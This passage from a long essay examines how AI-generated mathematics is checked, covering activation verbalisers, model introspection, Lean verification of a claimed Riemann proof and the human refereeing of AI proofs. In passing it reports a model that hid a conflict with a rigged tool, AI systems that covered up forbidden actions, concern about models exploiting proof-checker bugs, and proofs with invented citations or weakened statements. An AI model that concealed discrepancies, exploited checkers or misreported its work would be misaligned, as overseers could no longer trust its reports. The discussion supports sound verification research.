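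FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²),

where *h̄* is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The trained systems reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

The ground truth here is the activation, but a description can help to recover it without being true. For instance, the two copies might develop a private code. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so recovery probably depended mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

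A bigger problem is that the verbaliser made false claims about the input text at a substantial rate, which training did not reduce. Given a passage about Korean historical records, it named a source the passage never mentioned, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. A wrong but related name can still help the reconstructor produce nearly the right activation, so training does little to discourage such errors.

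Scores on tests with known answers rose during training, though sometimes only a little. On one classification test, the system for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83 to 86 per cent. Another language model could probably do well on these tests just by reading the input, so high scores show that the descriptions contain correct information, but not that they describe the model's reasoning.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme of a passage were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and that claims that recurred over neighbouring tokens were true more often than those that appeared once. Deleting a true claim also tended to damage the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this effect was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. They tested all of these patterns on claims about the input text, which anyone can check by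 reading it. Claims about what the model was inferring can't be checked this way, so they need support from a different method.

They give several examples of such support:

- **An ignored tool.** Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a code tool for a sum whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and went back to that value. An attribution graph agreed: features for a number ending in 91 were active while the model read the question, and they outweighed the tool's result.
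- **A changed rhyme.** The descriptions suggested that the model had planned to end a couplet with "rabbit" before it began the line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching edits in the description, turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own. The rhyme changed in about half of the attempts.
- **A reply in Russian.** An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply, and even before the word "vodka" in the prompt. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

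The Russian case is the most impressive of these because the descriptions pointed to a cause that the researchers could then find outside the model.

A simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, gives individual words for the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. Single words leave less room for an invented story, but they also show less about how the concepts relate. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) report preliminary results in which an improved version of the lens more reliably identified the intermediate values a model used in its reasoning.

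### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how neural networks work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team now focuses on research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while turning its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that do this, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

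Another reason is that written reasoning may be getting less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning traces of GPT-6 Astra are harder to monitor than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey also points to incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. After such incidents, investigators want to know what drove the model's decision, and the trace may not contain it.

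Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where the team can measure progress. These teams will probably deliver less than they once promised to anyone hoping for a full account of how a model found a new proof. The text tools may still help, since they take little effort to try when nobody has a hypothesis.

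### Can a model report on itself?

Some researchers think that asking a model to explain its output is pointless. In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that a model writes an explanation the same way it writes any other output. In Sarkar's view, a true account of how an output was produced would have to draw on the activations, parameters or training data behind it. The model has no access to these when it writes the explanation, so the explanation cannot reflect them. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they stand outside the process they appear to describe.

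Sarkar illustrates the harm with the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had tried to check a case by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and ChatGPT said it was.

The addition case fits Sarkar's argument well, but the claim that the model has no access to its earlier computation is too strong. Attention lets a model use internal results from earlier tokens as well as the words themselves. In the rigged-tool case, Claude Opus 4.6 relied on a value it had computed while reading the question but had not yet written down. Attention could in principle also carry information about a method into a later explanation, but experiments are needed to test whether it does.

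In one kind of experiment, researchers insert the activation pattern for a concept into a model and ask the model to report what is there. Because they chose the concept, they know the right answer. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* published in October 2025, reports evidence that models can introspect on their internal states. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues summarise the finding more modestly, saying that models can sometimes report the content of an inserted pattern. Occasional success refutes the claim that accurate reports are impossible, but it gives little reason to rely on any particular report. An inserted pattern can also make a word more likely without the model detecting anything, which a convincing test has to rule out. Naming one concept is also much easier than describing a method of several steps.

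Training can give a model the access and the incentive that it otherwise lacks. The verbaliser begins as a copy of the model it describes, and the researchers insert the activation directly into its prompt. Other researchers have trained models on labelled examples to predict a feature's label or how a model will behave after further training. The labels are the ground truth for those tasks, so a false description shows up as a wrong prediction on examples held back from training. But the verbaliser still invents details, so access and training don't guarantee a true report.

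As a rule for ordinary users, Sarkar's conclusion is therefore sounder than the argument for it. Users have no special reason to trust an explanation they request from a model as an account of how it reached its answer, but the explanation may still be useful. Sarkar notes that someone who asks a model for a spreadsheet formula mostly needs to know what the formula does, and that people's explanations to one another rarely mention what happened in their brains. Sarkar would have the model warn users that it can't explain its own behaviour and then offer arguments for and against its answer. Users can check those arguments on their merits, regardless of how the model produced them.

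### What inspection could add to a new solution

If a new proof depended on an obscure lemma that the trace never mentioned, the lemma might still appear unprompted in a text description of the activations, as Russian did in one. Researchers could then suppress the relevant features and see whether the model still found the proof. If it didn't, mathematicians would learn where the main idea came from and perhaps where else to apply it.

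None of the studies above did this for a result that no person had found. Lindsey and colleagues mostly traced short answers, with one graph per token, so a proof of 10,000 tokens would need 10,000 graphs. Researchers would first have to choose which steps to examine, perhaps by resampling the reasoning trace to find steps that changed the model's chance of success.

Lindsey and colleagues described to a model a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper right abdomen, and asked which other symptom to check. The model answered "visual disturbances". Its internal features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active even though the prompt never named the condition, and the pregnancy and blood pressure contributed most to activating them. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model instead suggested asking about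 decreased appetite, which would fit a gallbladder problem. A doctor could use this kind of inspection to see which signs the model relied on, but would still have to judge from medical knowledge whether they were the right ones.

The quality of a model's answer can also differ from the quality of the computation that produced it. For a man with fatigue and swollen ankles, the model suggested asking about chest pain. Features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, contributed to the answer, but the symptoms in the prompt activated them only weakly. Lindsey and colleagues still considered it an excellent question. In mathematics, whether an answer is correct does not depend on how the model reached it. Inspection might show whether a model recalled or calculated the factors of 8,633, but proving them correct requires multiplying them.

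## Proofs checked by computer, and the statement a person must still read

A long proof can be almost as easy to confirm as a multiplication if someone writes out every step in a form that a program can check. The reader then only has to make sure that the theorem proved is the one they asked about.

### From definitions to a checked theorem

A *proof assistant* is a program for writing mathematics as code and checking it. The results in this section use one called Lean. Here is a complete Lean theorem, which Sonny, in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, uses as an example of an honest one:

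`theorem demo_honest : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl`

The statement is between the colon and the `:=`, and the proof comes after the `:=`. The statement gets its meaning from definitions. Lean builds the whole numbers from 0 and a "next number" operation S, so 2 is S(S(0)). It defines addition by two rules: a + 0 = a, and a + S(b) = S(a + b). Applying them to 2 + 2 gives S(2 + S(0)), then S(S(2 + 0)), then S(S(2)), which is 4. The proof, `rfl`, uses the rule that anything equals itself, which is enough here because both sides work out to the same number.

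For harder theorems, the part after the `:=` becomes a long *proof term*, an expression that combines definitions, logical rules and earlier theorems. People and models usually write short commands, which Lean turns into the term. The *kernel*, a small part of the program, then accepts the term only if every step follows from the rules. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe this design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proof terms. The result of the check doesn't depend on whether a mathematician or a model wrote the term, or on how they arrived at it.

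Every proof rests on axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Roughly, the three standard axioms allow a user to treat statements that imply each other as equal, to choose an element from any non-empty collection, and to treat related objects as equal after grouping them. Users can add other axioms, including false ones, or write `sorry` in place of a missing proof. A command lists the axioms behind a theorem, including any `sorry` placeholder. Most projects also build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that many people have read and used.

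A theorem can pass all of these checks and still be worthless. For example:

`theorem strange (n : Nat) (h : n < n) : 2 + 2 = 5 := absurd h (Nat.lt_irrefl n)`

The theorem "if a whole number n is less than itself, then 2 + 2 = 5" is true because no number is less than itself, so the condition never applies. This is easy to spot in a one-line theorem, but when the conditions fill a page of abstract algebra, it can be hard to see that nothing satisfies them.

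Sonny wrote seven tiny files that all build without errors. One contains the genuine theorem above, five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and in one, 1 counts as prime. Listing the axioms exposes two of the six false results. Another skips the kernel during the ordinary build, and only rechecking exposes it. The remaining three pass every automatic check, including one by a second kernel, because they change what a definition or a type means. A person can catch them only by reading the statement together with the definitions it uses.

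### Certifying the Riemann proof

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis consists of 175,187 Lean files. Eight days before its release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published four criteria for judging such a proof: the formal statement has to be right, the code has to compile, the theorem it proves has to match that statement, and the proof has to be valid. The Lean and Mathlib communities used these criteria in their certification of 21 November.

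The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a guide for people with a proof to announce, warns that someone can easily write a complicated formula and name it `TheRiemannHypothesis` when it is something else. Alpöge's main theorem uses a definition of the Riemann hypothesis that was already in Mathlib. The zeros of the zeta function ζ govern how the prime numbers are spread out. The definition requires every complex number s with ζ(s) = 0 to have a real part of ½, except for the negative even numbers (−2, −4, −6 and so on) and the number 1.

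Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* tests this definition by removing the two exceptions one at a time. Without the exception for negative even numbers, the statement is false, because ζ(−2) = 0 and the real part of −2 is not ½. The exception for 1 is there because a function in Lean must have a value everywhere. The zeta function has no value at 1, so Mathlib's version has a meaningless one there, about −0.977. David Loeffler's first draft of the statement left out this exception, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed. If the value at 1 had been 0, the draft would have been false for a reason unrelated to primes. Because it is not 0, the statements with and without the exception are equivalent, and Lean has checked a proof of that.

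The mistakes to look for are those that make the statement too weak, such as an exception that covers too many numbers. A mistake that makes the statement false is not dangerous here, because a false statement has no valid proof. The exceptions in Mathlib's definition do not weaken the statement, since mathematicians already knew about the zeros at the negative even numbers and the function has no value at 1.

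The release also extends the result to Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, 19. These statements were new, though they use Mathlib's definitions. One of them covers zeros whose real part is more than 0 and less than 1. It would be false if "more than 0" were changed to "at least 0", because some of these functions have infinitely many zeros with real part 0. The statements take about twenty lines in total.

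Compiling the code mainly took computing power, and dozens of people did it. In Sutherland's run, all 175,187 modules compiled without errors. Sutherland also confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official copies, so nobody had tampered with the library. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that a second build, isolated from the network, produced exactly the same exported proof.

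A clean build doesn't show that the theorem called `riemannHypothesis` means what a reader expects, because one of the thousands of files could have changed a definition or a symbol. Comparing the text isn't enough, because identical text in different files can produce different things, as Böving, Rute and Wieser (2025) noted in a discussion among Lean users. So volunteers wrote a separate "challenge" file that imports only Mathlib and states the theorems, with placeholders for the proofs. Two independent tools, including Comparator, then confirmed that the release proves exactly these statements. According to Comparator's documentation, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, the guarantee holds only if the verifier controls the challenge file and the prover cannot alter it.

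The twenty lines also depend on many definitions written elsewhere. When Sutherland ran one of the comparison tools, it processed 51,692 declarations (definitions and lemmas) for the challenge file alone. A reader who accepts the statement is trusting that Mathlib's users have found any mistakes in the definitions it depends on.

To test the proof itself, volunteers exported it as a file of about 62 gigabytes, which contained no runnable code, and ran several independent kernels on it. According to Sutherland's page, nanoda, a kernel written in Rust, accepted it, as did con-leche, which checked 1,468,418 declarations in 3 minutes and 15 seconds. A third kernel, lean4lean, worked from the compiled modules. It accepted all but five of them on the first attempt, and accepted those five after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps. Older copies of two checkers declined the file because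 they did not support one kind of definition in it, not because they found an error. Jay reported in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (2026) that kernels written in C# and Java also accepted the proof.

The communities' statement of 21 November lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof. However, Maier wrote that the kernel was still checking it on the morning of 22 November, and that the last stage of the Comparator run Buzzard was waiting for was also still going. The kernel had already accepted every module separately, so the discrepancy mattered little.

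### Checking the checkers

Volunteers used several kernels because a kernel is a program and can have bugs, and a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another that different people wrote in a different language. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that people found very few serious kernel bugs for years, until AI models became good at finding them in 2026. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a flaw, since fixed, that could make a false proof look checked in stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof. Some Lean users worried that a model might exploit a bug instead of finding a proof, but Breitner had not yet seen one try this unless someone asked it to.

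Breitner's answer was con-leche, a kernel that comes with a proof of its own consistency. De Moura explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. If set theory is consistent, con-leche cannot accept a proof of a contradiction. A faulty compiler could still introduce errors when it turns con-leche into a running program, so Breitner used AI to produce a version in Rust, called con-ron, along with a proof that it follows the same algorithm.

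Claude wrote con-leche under Breitner's supervision, and Claude also found the Riemann proof. Accepting con-leche's result doesn't require trusting Claude, because the result rests on the consistency proof, which Lean's official kernel checked. The other kernels also gave the same result.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a much shorter proof of the same theorems. Rubinstein (2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*) had already repeated the main checks of the original proof on computers at the University of Waterloo, and then checked the shorter one. A full Comparator run took five hours, and all six kernels accepted the proof.

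| Check | Original proof (20–22 November) | Compact edition (26 November) |
|---|---|---|
| Modules compiled without errors | 175,187 | 794 |
| Axioms used | Lean's three standard ones | The same three |
| Official kernel, module by module | Accepted all | Accepted all |
| Comparison with the challenge file | Matched in two tools | Matched |
| Other kernels that accepted the proof | nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche, con-ron and others | nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche, con-ron |

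The two proofs use different versions of Mathlib, so the same lines may not mean the same thing in both. Artificial Wasteland reports that Sutherland found the top-level definitions were the same but some lower-level ones differed, and said nobody had formally checked their equivalence. Artificial Wasteland's own 32 theorems about the statements, such as the one on the exception at 1, compile with both versions. This makes a difference in meaning unlikely but does not prove that there is none.

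### Ten results with their own definitions

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, most of them on problems that had been open for decades. An internal model found the arguments, people wrote them up with its help, and the model then translated them into Lean. The formal proofs contain no placeholders and use only Lean's three standard axioms. OpenAI put the statements in separate files so that readers could find them easily.

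Kallel and El Louadi (2026) measured these files in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*. The proofs take up 21,581,745 bytes and the statements 56,901, so a person has to read only about a quarter of one per cent of the code. That part is still harder to read than the Riemann statement, because its twelve files introduce 218 definitions of their own to support 38 theorem statements.

The number of definitions varies a lot between results. The file on spherical codes, which are ways of spreading points over a sphere, has 60 definitions for four theorems. The file on the closest vector problem, a question about grids of points that matters in cryptography, has 40, including its own versions of a Turing machine and of NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Two other files need only three definitions each. Many people have read the definitions in Mathlib,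 but someone has to compare each of the 218 with its standard meaning from scratch.

Kallel and El Louadi criticise the release for not using Mathlib's definitions. This is good advice where Mathlib has the definitions needed, but new research will often need some that it lacks. Kallel and El Louadi also found the whole development listed as "agent-reviewed" in the project's own records. As they say, this does not prove that nobody at OpenAI read the statements.

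*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reviews 18 assessments by outside readers that together cover all ten results, and reports no confirmed error that still stands in any main result. Many of the assessments were partial. Two of the results also gained support from follow-up work, in which one mathematician proved a stronger version of the closest vector result and others reused the method behind a new kind of group. An early objection to the result on quantum games came from a reviewer's misreading, because automatic conversion of the PDF had dropped a bar above a symbol and turned a probability of failure into a probability of success.

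### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. Mathematicians can use any group to build a *von Neumann algebra*, a system of operators on a space that may have infinitely many dimensions. Different groups can produce the same algebra, but around 1980 Alain Connes conjectured that this never happens when the groups satisfy two conditions.

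One, the *infinite conjugacy class* (ICC) condition, requires that for every element g except the identity, hgh⁻¹ takes infinitely many values as h runs through the group. The other, *property (T)*, means roughly that whenever the group acts on such a space and almost fixes some vector, it fixes some non-zero vector exactly. OpenAI's model constructed an infinite family of different groups that satisfy both conditions and have the same algebra, which would refute the conjecture.

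A day later, J. L. Nielsen published an objection, which 梦晨 (2026) describes in detail in *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！“AI证对了每句话，但已跟原猜想无关”*. Nielsen traced the construction through 37,000 lines of code and argued that one of the groups satisfies neither condition. On this reading, the lemmas for ICC dealt with a transformed object and missed the central elements of the original group. A central element g commutes with every element h, so hgh⁻¹ is always g, and a group with a central element other than the identity cannot be ICC. Nielsen also wrote the objection in Lean, and it compiled. The abstract, which theHigherGeometer (2026) posted on Mastodon, concludes that the conjecture remains open.

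People can draw opposite conclusions from two valid Lean proofs if the proofs are about different groups. Nielsen's code could correctly show that one group is not ICC even if OpenAI's code is about a different group. A proof-checking kernel cannot determine which code describes the intended group.

Kallel and El Louadi treat the dispute as a special kind of mismatch. They accept that the formal statement includes the ICC condition and defines it in the standard way, but say the doubt is whether the lemmas apply to the construction actually used, which nobody can resolve by reading the statement alone. This seems wrong for a theorem that asserts only that certain groups exist. The kernel accepts such a theorem only after checking that the groups in the code have the stated properties, including ICC. The theorem would still hold even if OpenAI's written description misidentified these groups.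 An objection can therefore succeed only if one of the definitions or the kernel is wrong.

The definition of property (T) deserves an expert's attention. Lean sorts collections into levels called universes, and the statement tests the property only on spaces in the same universe as the group. Testing fewer spaces makes the condition easier to satisfy, so a counterexample is easier to find. Kallel and El Louadi leave open whether this restriction matters. It is probably harmless, because a space on which the property fails should contain a smaller one, about the size of the group, on which it also fails.

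Kallel and El Louadi report that a mathematician at OpenAI publicly rebutted the objection, and that commentators found an apparent error in its group theory and raised doubts about where the document came from. Some participants asked language models to decide who was right. At the end of August, Kallel and El Louadi still considered the dispute unresolved, because they could find no qualified specialist who had read the 223-line statement and reported publicly on what it means.

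By 10 September, Zhou, working independently of OpenAI with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, had constructed another pair of groups that refutes the conjecture. Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that the conjecture is false even if someone later finds a flaw in OpenAI's proof. Zhou's result did more to end the dispute than either side's Lean code. It does not reproduce the infinite family, which still depends on OpenAI's proof. Sienicki and Sienicki found one assessment of that proof, according to which the main construction is sound.

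### Other ways to miss the question

Even a careful project can get a statement slightly wrong. Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal balls fills more than π/√18 of space, or about 74 per cent. In 2017 Scharf pointed out a problem in Thomas Hales's work on a formal proof, which Kallel and El Louadi cite as their clearest example. For balls inside a larger ball of radius r, Hales had shown that

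density ≤ π/√18 + c/r.

Here c could depend on the arrangement, while the intended statement needed one c for all arrangements. The phrases "for every arrangement there is a c" and "there is a c for every arrangement" are easy to confuse in English. The weaker version still implies the 74 per cent limit, because for any single arrangement the extra term shrinks to nothing as r grows, but it does not give one error bound for all arrangements.

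Several of the other mismatches they describe are choices someone made for convenience. Each can be legitimate, but a reader has to check it.

| What changed | Example | What a reader must check |
|---|---|---|
| A different form of the question | The Kepler project used density in a finite container instead of a limit | That the usual statement follows |
| A private definition | The Connes file defines property (T) and the group's algebra itself | That each definition has its standard meaning |
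| A narrower range | Property (T) covers only spaces in the group's universe | That the omitted cases make no difference |
| A home-made model of computing | The closest vector file defines its own Turing machines | That it agrees with the usual model |

A formal theorem may also contain an assumption that its announcement leaves out. In *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, Buzzard describes reading a Lean proof of the counterexample to the Erdős unit distance conjecture. The proof showed only that the counterexample follows from a deep theorem, which the code did not prove.

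Sometimes the formal theorem is right but covers less than the accompanying papers. In December 2026 OpenAI released six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that a space with the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere must also match it smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof establishes one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also claim that there are infinitely many such spaces, but a reader has to rely on the papers themselves for that result.

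A question may have several versions. In September, OpenAI's agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) point out in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that many people mean the version without such a force when they speak of the Navier–Stokes problem. Translating the proof into Lean and checking it took 17 hours. When the paper was written, mathematicians were still reviewing the proof, including whether the Lean statement matched the mathematical claim.

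Mismatches also turn up in the collections of formal problems that researchers use to test AI provers. 梦晨 cites an audit of five Lean benchmarks that produced 4,833 findings, including statements with counterexamples, theorems with conditions that nothing satisfies, and unsound axioms. All had passed machine checking. One statement can produce several findings, so the total doesn't show what share of the problems were faulty. The audit does suggest that a model's benchmark score can include solutions to problems that nobody meant to set.

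Placeholders are easier to find, although a search for the word `sorry` can mislead. Challenge files contain it on purpose because they state theorems without proving them. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against counting these placeholders as gaps in OpenAI's proofs, which are recorded as having no placeholders for the main results.

### Fetzer's argument

In 1979, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis wrote that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process, as people read, doubt, simplify, teach and use it. They argued that formal proofs that programs work correctly were too long and tedious for anyone to treat that way, so they would never earn the same trust. Part of their argument no longer holds, since nobody has to read the steps of the Riemann proof to know that they are valid. But people who followed a proof also used to have to understand the objects in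 it, and would often notice if the theorem was about the wrong ones.

In 1988, James Fetzer argued more narrowly that a formal proof relates formal objects to one another. It can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification describes what a physical machine will do, because the machine is not a formal object. Kallel and El Louadi apply this to mathematics. Proving that a formal statement S captures an informal question Q requires a formal version of Q, say S′. The kernel can then verify that S and S′ are equivalent, but not that S′ captures Q. Adding a third version would raise the same problem, so someone eventually has to judge whether a formula means what people meant by the question.

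In *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (2026), Gunton discusses a bug in a system for producing cryptographic proofs that a program ran correctly. A security team had formally verified strong properties of certain parts of the system. Users needed to know which parts and which properties to understand what the verification ruled out.

Fetzer's argument shows that a formal proof cannot certify the match. It does not settle how good the evidence for a match can be, and there are several useful replies on that point.

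A shared library lets many people make the final judgement repeatedly, though they still have to make it. When Alpöge used Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, it had already been revised from an awkward first draft and had received years of expert attention. Neither Alpöge nor Claude chose the definition to suit the proof. This is a large advantage over a definition introduced with the result it supports. The library helps less at the edge of research, where a result may depend on notions that few people have used.

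Independent restatement can help there. Two people can formalise a question separately and let the kernel prove their versions equivalent, although both may have misunderstood it in the same way. It is better still to derive a consequence in completely different terms. According to Maier, volunteers combined the Riemann proof with an existing formalization to obtain Robin's inequality, which is known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. It concerns the sum of the divisors of a whole number n, written σ(n). For every n above 5,040,

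σ(n) < e^γ · n · log log n,

where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. For n = 10,080, for instance, the divisors add up to 39,312, and the limit is about 39,878. A reader can understand this statement without knowing how Mathlib defines the zeta function. If that definition had been badly wrong, it is hard to see how the proof could have led to the right inequality about divisors.

When the informal object is a program, one can also test whether the formal version matches it. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had AI agents write Lean copies of functions from the program that runs most Python code. They tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. A second agent then reviewed the work, and 4,071 functions passed. This makes a serious mismatch much less likely, but it does not refute Fetzer, because a copy could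 still differ on an input that nobody tried. A conjecture can't be run, but mathematicians can do something similar by proving that a new definition gives the expected answer in familiar cases. Artificial Wasteland's theorems about the zeta function are an example.

The most disputed reply is to let AI agents compare the definitions. Kallel and El Louadi say that only people can do this, citing Fetzer's argument. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) likewise describes checking that the formal statement is the intended theorem as the part of the job that "still has to be human". But Fetzer's argument is about formal proof, and a language model that compares a Lean definition with a textbook and reports a difference is making an informal judgement, as a person would. Experiments are needed to find out how often such judgements are right.

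The stronger objection to agent reviewers is that their mistakes may not be independent. A model that misunderstood property (T) when it wrote a definition may misunderstand it again when it reviews one, and so may another model with similar training. A review by an agent is therefore weak evidence on its own, particularly if the prover chose the agent. The review is more useful when it contains something a person or a kernel can confirm, such as a group that satisfies the formal condition but not the intended one.

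Kallel and El Louadi suggest that journals should require a named expert to read the formal statement and should record who did it, as software projects do for code reviews. Authors would also list which definitions came from a shared library and which they wrote themselves. For the Connes statement, reading the 223 lines might take a qualified reader an afternoon, but Kallel and El Louadi estimate that certifying all the definitions could take days. Few people know both von Neumann algebras and Lean well enough to do it, and they usually get neither pay nor credit for the work.

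## Checking arguments written in ordinary language

Most of the arguments that AI models produce never become Lean code. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 results in mathematics, all from one internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that only 42 per cent of the results came with a complete Lean certificate. For the others, readers had to rely on a prose argument. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), within days OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen more.

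Checking prose takes a lot of expert time. Gusev and Bernal Neira ran swarms of AI agents on problems in optimization and physical science for a few weeks, and estimate that they would need months to review the output in full. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists in which 46 per cent of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output. The checker can be an expert referee, a model that grades the whole argument, or a model that scores it step by step.

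### Thirty referees for 39 proofs

The First Proof project tests AI systems on research problems that mathematicians have solved but whose solutions they haven't yet published, so a model can't look up the answer. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's first formally graded test, which had ten problems in fields from computability theory to von Neumann algebras. Each problem had a human proof of at most eight pages that an outside expert had refereed.

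The organisers ran four systems themselves, with no human help and a 24-hour limit. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, with a single prompt per problem. The others were *harnesses*, programs that call models many times to work on one problem. ProofCouncil came from ETH Zurich and Aarhus, and the other two from UCLA and Princeton.

The systems produced 39 solutions instead of 40 because a technical fault left ProofCouncil with nine. About thirty specialists met at Harvard for two days to referee them. Two or three read each solution, without knowing which system had written it, and chose one of four grades. If a referee found an error but judged that a specialist could fix it so clearly that nobody would need to review the correction, the solution needed only "minor revisions" and passed. Otherwise, it needed "major revisions" or deserved rejection. A correct and comprehensible proof passed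 even if its writing or citations were bad.

Seven of the ten problems received a passing solution from at least one of the four systems, but no single system produced passing solutions to more than six.

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
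| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Princeton harness | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

The Princeton team reported technical faults that corrupted its run, so its row may understate what the system could do.

A passing solution could also be incomplete. One problem, originally stated with weighted random variables, can be illustrated with shareholders who together own a whole company and each independently vote yes with probability *p*. The task is to find every *p* for which, however the shares are divided, the yes voters have at least a probability *p* of holding at least a fraction *p* of the shares. Anyone can check a counterexample. If three people hold equal shares and *p* = 0.4, at least two must vote yes to reach that fraction. The chance of that is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352, less than 0.4. Showing that a value of *p* works for *every* division of the shares takes a proof.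 ProofCouncil gave one for *p* = 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, and for one further family of values. It passed because the mathematicians who set the problem also had only a partial answer.

### What the referees caught

Several of the rejected proofs looked complete. The table gives some of the errors and the kind of check that exposes each one.

| Error | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented theorem | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro "quoted" a theorem that nearly restated the problem, and credited it to a paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem | Opening the paper, which contains no such theorem |
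| Invented definition | The Princeton harness gave a wrong definition of the main property in the question, citing a paper older than the definition | Knowing the field |
| Misquoted result | In a problem on a randomly disturbed heat equation, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a result as true everywhere when it holds *almost* everywhere | Comparing the claim with the cited result |
| Easier question | The UCLA harness proved a weaker theorem than the one in the question | Comparing the conclusion with the question |
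| False inequality | The Princeton harness compared two quantities that grow at different rates | Doubling every length |

The last error takes a minute to find. If every length doubles, one side of the inequality grows 16-fold and the other 32-fold, so the inequality can't hold at every size. The misquoted result, a step described in the submission as the "key point", is much harder to spot, and Abouzaid and colleagues say that a non-expert would struggle to isolate it.

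The referees repeatedly found that AI solutions explained routine steps in meticulous detail but passed quickly over the hardest ones, sometimes with a phrase such as "standard arguments". A referee therefore has to know which steps should be difficult. Tao (2026) argues in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* that human authors usually leave signs of difficulty, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark. A polished AI text can make easy and hard steps look equally simple, so readers don't know where to read more carefully.

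Even rejecting a solution can take a lot of work. ProofCouncil's solution to a problem in tropical geometry relied on a "fact" for which it gave two citations, one covering only a special case and the other irrelevant. The referees spent a long time trying to prove it themselves. They thought it was probably true but that proving it would take substantial work, and they debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions.

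An accept-or-reject verdict hides the difference between a proof that is wrong and one that has not been fully checked. In their audit of OpenAI's August proofs, Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish confirmed errors, unresolved gaps, omissions that a reader can fill, and steps that nobody has checked deeply enough to judge. For example, two reviews of the proof of Ehrhart's volume conjecture found no error, but one asked for minor revisions and the other for major ones, because some steps were too compressed to verify. The proof has therefore been neither refuted nor fully verified.

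### Penalties for wrong proofs

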